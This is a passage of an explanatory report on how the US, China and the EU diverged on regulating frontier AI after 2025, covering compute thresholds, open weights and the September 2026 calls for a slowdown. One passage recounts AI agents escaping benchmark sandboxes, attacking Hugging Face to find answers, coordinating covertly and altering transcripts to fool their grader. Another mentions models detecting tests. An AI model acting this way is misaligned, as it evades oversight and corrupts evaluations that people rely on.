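# How the United States, China and the European Union Have Diverged on Regulating Frontier AI Since 2025

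## Frontier AI and the rules that existed before 2025

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three leading American AI companies, called for slower development of the most capable AI models. President Donald Trump dismissed the risks of AI as a hoax (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). China's foreign ministry spoke of fearmongering, a reply that KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) links to the Anthropic chief's demand for continued limits on chip sales to China. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, endorsed the call for slower development (Reuters, *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks*, 2026).

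Since January 2025, the United States has relied on presidential decisions, existing law and promises by companies to govern frontier AI. China has kept tight state control over AI services at home while calling for open sharing and cooperation abroad, and the European Union has placed binding duties on developers. Their positions were closer in November 2023, when all three signed the same declaration about the dangers of frontier AI models.

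### Frontier models and computing power

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, the model processes enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, including writing, programming and operating a computer. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

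Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. The term is deliberately relative, so a frontier model of 2024 may be ordinary two years later. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the United States, China and the European Union all accepted, defines the frontier as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, plus some specialised systems with harmful capabilities. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed limit of size or computing power. It includes agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. A model can therefore become more dangerous without retraining,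 once somebody gives it tools, permissions and access to a network.

That is good enough for a diplomatic text but not much use in a law, because a company needs to know beforehand whether the law applies to it. Legislators therefore looked for something they could count and settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a single NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at 312 trillion a second. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act set one at 10²⁵, which would take roughly 53,000 of those chips a week at full speed.

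The argument for using training compute as a proxy for danger starts with scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between training compute and the size of a model's errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and greater capability raises the stakes because people can misuse the model for more things and more of them come to depend on it. Compute is also a practical measure, since a developer can estimate it before training begins and an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can verify it. Because compute rises with cost, a threshold mostly leaves small firms alone. A developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which largely achieves the regulator's aim.

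Heim and Koessler favour such thresholds but call compute an imperfect proxy. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more compute would have, while fine-tuning usually uses around 1% of the original compute. This problem has probably grown since they wrote. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, progress since January 2025 has come increasingly from these later refinements and from extra computation while the model is in use, which a count of training operations leaves out entirely.

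Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of what a model can do should then determine the precautions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues more bluntly that compute thresholds should not be used to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

### Open weights and the harms that regulators fear

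After training a model, the developer decides who gets the weights. It can keep them on its own servers and let customers use the model over the internet, which lets it watch for misuse, turn users away, fix faults or withdraw the model. Or it can publish them, creating an open-weight model (often loosely called open source) that anyone can download, run and modify. Researchers and organisations with little money benefit a good deal from open-weight models. But, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, nobody can recall these models after release, and users can remove their safeguards more easily and run them where no one is monitoring. Any rule that assumes the developer's continuing control, such as an order to take a dangerous model off the market, is therefore much less effective once the weights are public.

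There is more evidence for cyberattacks than for any other harm that regulators connect with frontier AI. The same report describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and it records that criminal groups and state-linked attackers are actively using general-purpose AI. Defenders can use the same tools, and the experts did not settle whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. American policy shifted towards security in response to the release in 2026 of models capable of powerful cyberattacks, according to eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), an AFP survey of the three approaches.

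The worry about biological and chemical weapons is that a model could supply the expertise a novice lacks. General-purpose systems can already provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. It is hard to assess how much the remaining obstacles, such as obtaining materials and equipment, hold people back, and nobody can responsibly run a full test of whether a novice could build a weapon with a model's help.

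Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and cannot readily be stopped. The World Internet Conference notes that evidence on catastrophic risks, which include loss of control, comes mainly from laboratory tests and expert judgement. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that systems of the time lacked the abilities to pose this danger, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

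Their evidence stopped in December 2025, and later events seem to weaken the judgement. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. Von der Leyen told the European Parliament about agents that had escaped the environments built to contain them or inserted malicious code. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she treated these cases as an early sign of worse to come.

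Governments have to decide on rules while the evidence is still uneven, a problem experts call the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may impose measures that do nothing or do harm, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed.

### Kinds of regulation

The tools available to the three governments differ mainly in when they take effect and in what happens to a company that falls short.

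Approval before release means that a developer may not offer a model until an authority has agreed, which is how most countries treat new medicines. The developer has to make its case first, and the authority can stop a product before it hurts anyone. China comes closest to this. AI services that regulators there consider able to shape public opinion or mobilise society must register before their public launch, according to The Straits Times' *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*. Approval is difficult to apply to frontier models because tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards, so an authority might delay a harmless model and approve a harmful one. Approval also takes time, so support for it depends partly on whether one wants the technology to slow down.

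Disclosure and risk-management rules let the developer decide whether to release a model. The law requires the company to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents to the authorities, and a regulator can penalise the company if it doesn't. The AI Act works this way for general-purpose models. Such rules interfere less with business than requiring approval before release, but the regulator depends heavily on what the company finds and reports, and developers have commercial reasons to withhold important information.

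Liability takes effect only after harm, when someone who has suffered a loss sues and a court decides whether the developer must pay. Nobody has to foresee the harm, and the prospect of damages gives companies a reason to be careful. Liability is weakest in the most worrying cases for frontier AI, where victims cannot trace the damage to one model or the damage exceeds anything the company could pay. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers currently bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create.

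A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company has no legal obligation to keep. Companies can make one in weeks, and it can cover technical matters that legislators do not yet understand. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they would manage risks as their models became more capable. A competitor's progress gives a company a reason to drop such a promise, and if it does, it may suffer embarrassment but no legal penalty.

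Governments mix these tools. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that follow it can use it to show that they meet binding duties. The United States has no comprehensive national AI law, but companies there are still subject to general laws, which already give agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission authority over software.

### The position at the end of 2024

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) called a "world-first agreement". They recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They gave developers a particularly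 strong responsibility for ensuring safety, including through testing, and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

The declaration created no legal duties. Its signatories also agreed that national approaches might differ according to circumstances and legal frameworks, and that governments should consider the value of regulation that favours innovation. The United States, China and the European Union could therefore adopt different rules later without breaking the agreement.

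American policy at the time combined voluntary commitments with reporting requirements. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their models for security problems before release and to share information about risks. Biden issued Executive Order 14110 that October. According to Heim and Koessler, the order required companies to notify the government when they were developing or planning a model above the compute threshold, report how they protected its weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or misbehave. Companies did not need the government's consent to release a model. Because the requirements came from an executive order, the next president could revoke them.

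The EU had chosen legislation. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from spam filters, which face no specific requirements, to manipulative systems that the Act bans. General-purpose models have separate rules. The law presumes that a model above the compute threshold carries systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale risk of the most capable models. The model's developer then has extra duties to test it, reduce its risks and report incidents. These duties did not yet apply at the end of 2024. The World Internet Conference gives 2 August 2025 as the date from which the obligations for general-purpose models apply.

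China already had binding rules. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued interim measures for generative AI services. Such rules cover the lawful origin of training data, the handling of personal information and the content a service may produce, and they focus on services that reach the public. An early draft of a Chinese AI law listed training compute among the criteria for "critical AI" that would need stricter security, as Heim and Koessler mention, but China still has no single AI law.

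At the end of 2024, the United States and the EU were closer to each other on frontier models than either was to China. Both used training compute to decide which models to cover, and both wanted developers to notify the authorities, test their models and keep them secure, but only the EU had put this into a statute.

### Turning points since January 2025

eNCA and IBTimes UK's *3 Years After ChatGPT, the World Still Can't Agree on AI Rules* (2026) give many of the main dates between January 2025 and November 2026:

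- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day back in office.
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 measures to speed up development. The EU publishes its Code of Practice.
- **2 August 2025:** The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **December 2025:** Trump directs officials to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers too restrictive.
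- **1 January 2026:** An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law brings AI into Chinese national law.
- **May 2026:** EU negotiators reach a provisional agreement on the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act.
- **June 2026:** Trump sets up a voluntary system under which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most powerful models.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI models attack Hugging Face. In Shanghai, 29 countries sign the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization.
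- **2 August 2026:** The Commission's AI Office gains full power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models.
- **12 September 2026:** Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publishes his call for a slowdown.
- **14 September 2026:** Chinese authorities release the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).
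- **September 2026:** The United States and China agree to set up an incident channel, a line of communication about AI incidents.
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

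## The calls for regulation in September 2026 and how each government answered

### What led up to the calls

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already called for binding rules on frontier AI in a June 2026 essay. Anthropic had until then supported laws that make developers disclose more about their models, such as California's SB 53, but Amodei now thought the risks were clear enough to go further. He compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. He argued that regulation should follow the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration and require technical testing.

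Others in the industry made similar calls in July. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (2026), more than a thousand people at AI laboratories asked for a mechanism for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of model capabilities so that safety measures can keep up.

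The incident that everyone later cited also happened in July, when OpenAI was running models through ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well they can exploit software vulnerabilities. About 1,200 agents escaped their sandboxes, the isolated computing environments meant to contain them, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight to the legal side of a slowdown. Roughly 95% ran an internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds of the agents attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board.

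The agents seem to have been trying to get a good score. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative that is hostile to Amodei's proposals, says they communicated through a software repository that their sandboxes shared. They broke into Hugging Face because they believed some of the answers were there, then altered the transcripts of their activity to trick the automated grader. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, so a law against the malicious use of AI would not have helped. OpenAI afterwards paused its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and temporarily stopped work on its next model, Astra.

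The public was slow to notice the attack. The writer Jasmine Sun recalled on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* that in mid-August people were much more worked up about data centres. New reports then showed that the attack had been far worse than outsiders had thought.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of training, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He added that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives soften their language for the press. When *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced his first post nine days later, the post had 172 million views. Coxon's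 account of his colleagues' beliefs is weaker evidence about the models than the July incident. But Sun thought his posts reached people far outside the field, and that a public already angry about data centres had now joined specialists worried about agents.

### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He demanded that the industry "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and gave two reasons for changing his mind.

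The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Amodei wrote that since about the summer this had drastically sped up progress at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. It had hurt nobody and cost little, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of more capable agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, though his company has access to its own unreleased models. He also reported that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

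Under pacing, as Amodei defines it, training and technical progress continue, but companies take enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, which gives researchers something to study, and he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His case therefore depends on whether safety researchers would use the time well. If the hardest problems only appear in more capable models, a delay now would help less than he hopes.

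He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order.

Amodei proposes that each frontier company host **embedded evaluators**, a team from an outside organisation (such as the evaluation group METR) with ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. He cites banking as a precedent, because supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step at once. Its evaluators would get access badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as internal risk staff, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). The company could black out only passages sensitive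 for security, legal or business reasons. Amodei put the evaluators first because without them nobody could verify a promise to slow down, and a company that suspects its rivals of cheating has little reason to keep its own.

**Coordination among democracies.** Under this proposal, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, is an obstacle because a pacing agreement could look like a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Holland & Knight finds that existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, offer only partial protection. Amodei therefore asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or to permit them through a narrow antitrust waiver. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he said he preferred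 regulating all US frontier companies, since that would also cover those unwilling to cooperate.

Under global coordination, the United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that these are possible and verifiable. Global pacing would need China's participation. Amodei, who called China by far the most advanced autocracy in AI, was sceptical that it would work.

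As Qubit explains, Amodei also held that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese projects allowed, because beyond that point those projects would overtake them. With a one-year lead, for example, they could spend up to a year on safety work. To protect the lead and so allow more time for this work, Amodei wanted the United States to keep refusing to sell advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wanted it to act against smuggling and unauthorised distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities. Two days before the essay, Anthropic had reported that actors linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had used 151 million interactions with Claude to copy the model's capabilities.

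Amodei did not mention Europe. Constantin pointed out on the day of publication that much of what Amodei described had been binding there under the AI Act since August 2025. But the Act doesn't limit how fast a company may improve its models, and it can't exempt competitors from American antitrust law.

### Support and dissent in the industry

Amodei's main rivals agreed within hours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was "right" (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*). Hassabis joined them the same day, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated agreement. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Altman, Musk and Hassabis as endorsing "variations" of the proposal, which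 is probably the safest reading. Altman's promise was about access for evaluators, and agreeing that the frontier needs pacing does not commit a company to any particular speed.

Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, the leading designer of chips for training AI, disagreed. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he had spoken against a slowdown two days before the essay appeared. Huang considers the risks overblown. He also has an obvious commercial interest in fast development, much as the companies calling for rules may have an interest in rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow.

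### The American reply

President Donald Trump first answered the calls for regulation during a trip to Ireland. He said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, The Straits Times reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

On 13 September David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, wrote on X that he would support companies if they slowed down because their unreleased models frightened them, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He doubted that their motives were purely altruistic, since a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous product-liability claims. He also said the call for regulation looked like regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors.

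Trump went further on 14 September, calling the warnings "a hoax" in a live phone call with Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. He added, "The robots are not going to be taking over the world." In a post the same day, he called the efforts to make his administration slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. In another post, he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

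Trump and Sacks reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks suspected them of wanting regulation because it would protect their position. These reasons are hard to reconcile, because the same rules are unlikely to both ruin Anthropic and entrench it. Sacks's suspicion had the longer history in the administration. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance had urged governments to ask who benefits when a large incumbent requests safety rules.

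Sacks was right that Anthropic could slow down without anyone's consent, and it could also admit evaluators on its own. His answer is weaker on coordination, which was the reason for asking the government for help. A company that slows down alone gives its competitors an advantage, and companies that agree to slow down together risk an antitrust case. Product liability gives each company a reason to be careful, but it does not solve the coordination problem.

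In June the administration had used export control law to halt Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a few weeks, because it feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity safeguards. In September Trump rejected both the claim that AI might escape human control and a general slowdown as the remedy, but he kept the power to act against a particular model when the government saw a security problem.

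### The Chinese reply

The first Chinese answers came on Sunday 13 September. In an editorial, the state-run newspaper Global Times described Amodei's essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes a further passage, in which the newspaper accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly on advanced AI and to shut China out of global governance. (Alberto credits the "playbook" phrase to Xi Jinping, China's leader, but KPBS trace it to the editorial.)

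The editorial had some basis in the text, since Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", and his plan relied on denying China the chips it would need to catch up. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research centre, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States sought it while restricting China's access to computing power. A Chinese official could accept everything Amodei wrote about swarms of agents and still reject a deal that slows both countries while protecting the American lead.

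On the same Sunday, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also published an essay on the dangers of AI. He named the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI and warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now quickly find large numbers of software vulnerabilities and carry out complex hacks, which he considered a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. Foreign intelligence agencies, he wrote, were using AI to collect Chinese state data, trade secrets and personal information. He added that the technology could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security" in the hands of "hostile forces".

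Chen's essay shows that a senior official took the offensive power of frontier models seriously at a time when the American president was calling the alarm a hoax. Chen and Amodei both worried about cyberattacks, but Chen's main concern was who controls the models, while Amodei's was that nobody would control them. Chen's concern is more naturally a reason for stronger Chinese AI and tighter security than for slower development.

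Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, gave the official reply when asked about the essay at a press conference on Monday 14 September. "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance," he said, adding that this served no one's interest and that all parties should work together on AI. He could hardly have accepted the essay's terms the day after the Global Times editorial, but he left open the possibility of cooperation.

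These Chinese statements focused on containment and on the misuse of AI by foreign powers. They were narrower than Trump's rejection, but the Chinese government has rejected any suggestion of a slowdown, according to The Straits Times. China updated its AI safety framework on 14 September to address threats to the political system, ideology and infrastructure, but in the newspaper's view these safeguards are not meant to hold back Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

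A dispute over distillation had already strained the exchange. In the week before the essay, the FBI and two other American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly. By asking for action against distillation, Amodei was therefore taking a side in this dispute.

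### The European reply

Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman for technology, answered questions about the essay at a briefing in Brussels on 14 September. According to the Cypriot newspaper Politis, he said the EU was at the forefront of AI safety because it already had a law in force, under which the Commission had sent its first requests for information. When a journalist asked whether the Commission wanted frontier development to go faster or slower, Regnier said it favoured innovation, provided that companies complied fully with the AI Act. He left it to the companies to decide whether to stop developing unsafe models.

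Regnier said the Commission would not lower its safety standards and that companies had to prove their services were safe for European citizens to use. Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*, a Turkish report of the same briefing, confirms that he placed the burden of proof on companies. He added that the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to most of the latest models and was testing them. He did not know of any approach from Anthropic about pacing.

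Regnier's answer was about services that companies offer to Europeans, but Amodei was mostly worried about what happens inside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents had escaped there during a test of a model that no customer could use.

Two days later von der Leyen spoke directly about development in her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament. She said that the heads of the most advanced AI companies now favoured pacing and a slowdown in work on self-improving models. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. Reuters described this as backing for a pause, but she, like Amodei, spoke of slowing down, which is a weaker position.

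Her emphasis also differed from Amodei's. According to Help Net Security, von der Leyen based much of her argument on hacking. She warned that models in development would allow attacks on a scale that people had never thought possible and would soon be in the hands of adversaries, leaving European governments and companies exposed. She therefore argued that Europe should support slowing frontier AI development and acquire more computing power and AI capabilities of its own, particularly for national security.

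Von der Leyen announced little that would slow AI developers down. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists the speech's commitments, including an invitation to the main frontier laboratories to discuss how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", and continued work with like-minded partners on evaluation, verification and early warning. She named Canada and the United Kingdom among those partners. The list contains no new law or limit on capabilities, but it does include initiatives in November to spread industrial AI in areas such as health, transport, manufacturing and defence.

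The Commission had nonetheless moved in two days from pointing to its law to endorsing a slower pace of development, after its spokesman had declined to take a side on the question. The shift may reflect the difference between a press briefing and a president's speech. Policy also changed less than tone, because in both cases companies would decide how fast to develop AI and the AI Act would govern their obligations to the public.

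### What the replies meant for the plan

Amodei's steps depended on different governments, so the refusals affected some steps more than others. He could begin the first, embedded evaluators, on his own. None of the replies ruled it out, and Sacks's argument even supported voluntary measures of this kind. The second step needed the American government, which alone could grant the antitrust waiver or regulate all American frontier companies, so Trump's opposition was enough to block it. Von der Leyen's support could not change that, since most of the companies concerned were American. Cooperation with China needed the agreement of both the American and Chinese governments, and each was then more concerned with the other's ambitions than with a common limit.

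Later in September the two governments agreed to set up the incident channel, and six companies signed the White House Accord, which recommends steps similar to embedded evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei welcomed both developments and reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. One of them is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic is paying $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. A contract of that size limits an evaluator's independence, whatever rights it has to publish.

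### The calls of late November and December

In his second essay, Amodei asked much more of the state than in his first. He proposed that legislation rest on five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a critical commentary, describes some of the details. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the model's release and even its training.

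In September Amodei had wanted permission for companies to coordinate, and had preferred regulation if possible. He was now describing a power to refuse approval before a model exists. This would address the weakness in Regnier's position, because it would apply to work in the laboratory. It would also give officials very wide discretion over the technology, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that tests before release do not reliably predict its dangers. Amodei still considered a full stop infeasible and undesirable. As a first step, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

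Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a different proposal on the same day. They wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

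A limit of this kind needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. It expresses how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. The measure is appealing because it is a single number and because models that predict text better are generally more capable.

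Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious for a safety rule, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company at the limit could therefore keep increasing its model's abilities this way. OpenAI paused this kind of training after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

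Compute thresholds similarly miss later improvements. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had raised the general problem on ChinaTalk's podcast in September, arguing that nobody can measure the frontier. He still preferred "pacing" to "pause".

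## The American position: keep the lead, rely on existing law and company self-policing

When Trump dismissed the September calls for a slowdown, he was defending a policy his administration had followed since its first week. The administration is strongly inclined against new rules, but it is ready to act against a particular model or company when officials see a threat to national security.

### The administration's case

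The American argument starts from competition with China. On its AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the White House describes a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. If that is right, the American lead is a safety measure, because it determines whose army, intelligence services and companies have the most capable systems. A rule that slows American developers but not Chinese ones would then weaken American security, and its supporters would have to show that it prevents more harm than it causes. Amodei accepts a good deal of this, but unlike the administration, he would give up part of the lead to do safety work.

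Officials also argue that existing law covers misconduct. In his order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under the statutes on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices, and people harmed by a company can sue it.

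This works well against a criminal who uses AI agents as a tool. It fits the July attack on Hugging Face less well, because the federal hacking statute punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally. Civil liability might fill the gap, but some members of both parties seem to doubt that victims have a clear claim today. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills that would create new rights to sue over hacking by AI agents, one of which has a Republican sponsor.

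Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office and has helped lead its AI policy since October, thinks a fixed law could become obsolete almost at once. In Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026), he warns against building a regulatory scheme on the assumption of "a static set of knowledge". The shortcomings of compute thresholds support his view. But Congress can set the duties in statute and let an agency update the technical tests, as it has done for aircraft and drugs.

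The administration's complaint about state laws is more practical. A developer normally offers the same model in all fifty states. If each state has its own rules for building it, the developer must satisfy all of them, and the strictest state's rules effectively apply nationwide. Trump wants a single national framework instead, which he says the country needs to keep pace with China. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned that companies could use safety concerns to obtain rules that work as a "moat" against competitors.

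### From the revocation of Biden's order to the order of June 2026

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending the requirement to notify the government of very large training runs. Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. By June 2026 the White House listed eleven AI orders since his return to office, on subjects from data-centre permits to childhood cancer.

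The AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership in diplomacy and security. It consists mainly of instructions to the government itself. On the day it was published, Trump signed orders to speed up permits for data centres, promote exports of American AI technology, and keep what he calls "woke AI" out of federal agencies.

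Some of Biden's approach survived. His AI Safety Institute, which tested models for the Commerce Department, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and continued testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The Action Plan gave it the lead on national security evaluations. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had made in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. CAISI has no permanent basis in statute, so this administration or the next could close it.

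On 11 December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice and Commerce departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He also directed the Commerce Department to use federal broadband money as leverage and other agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants. Sacks promised to spare state laws that protect children online.

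Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, objected that "an executive order can't block states". He was broadly right, because overriding state law with federal law, known as preemption, normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. A president can tell his lawyers to sue and his agencies to withhold money, but a state willing to bear both keeps its law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress, in a legislative framework, to replace the state rules with one national standard.

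Security became more prominent that spring, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model led officials to consider reviewing models before release. The resulting draft order would have given the government up to 90 days of early access. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). In late May, with AI executives already invited to the White House, Trump abruptly postponed the signing, as Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) recounts. He said he did not want the government to slow innovation. The order he signed on 2 June was nearly identical, except that it allowed 30 days and included the commerce secretary in the consultations.

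### How the pre-release review works

The text in the Federal Register sets out a procedure that a developer can enter or ignore:

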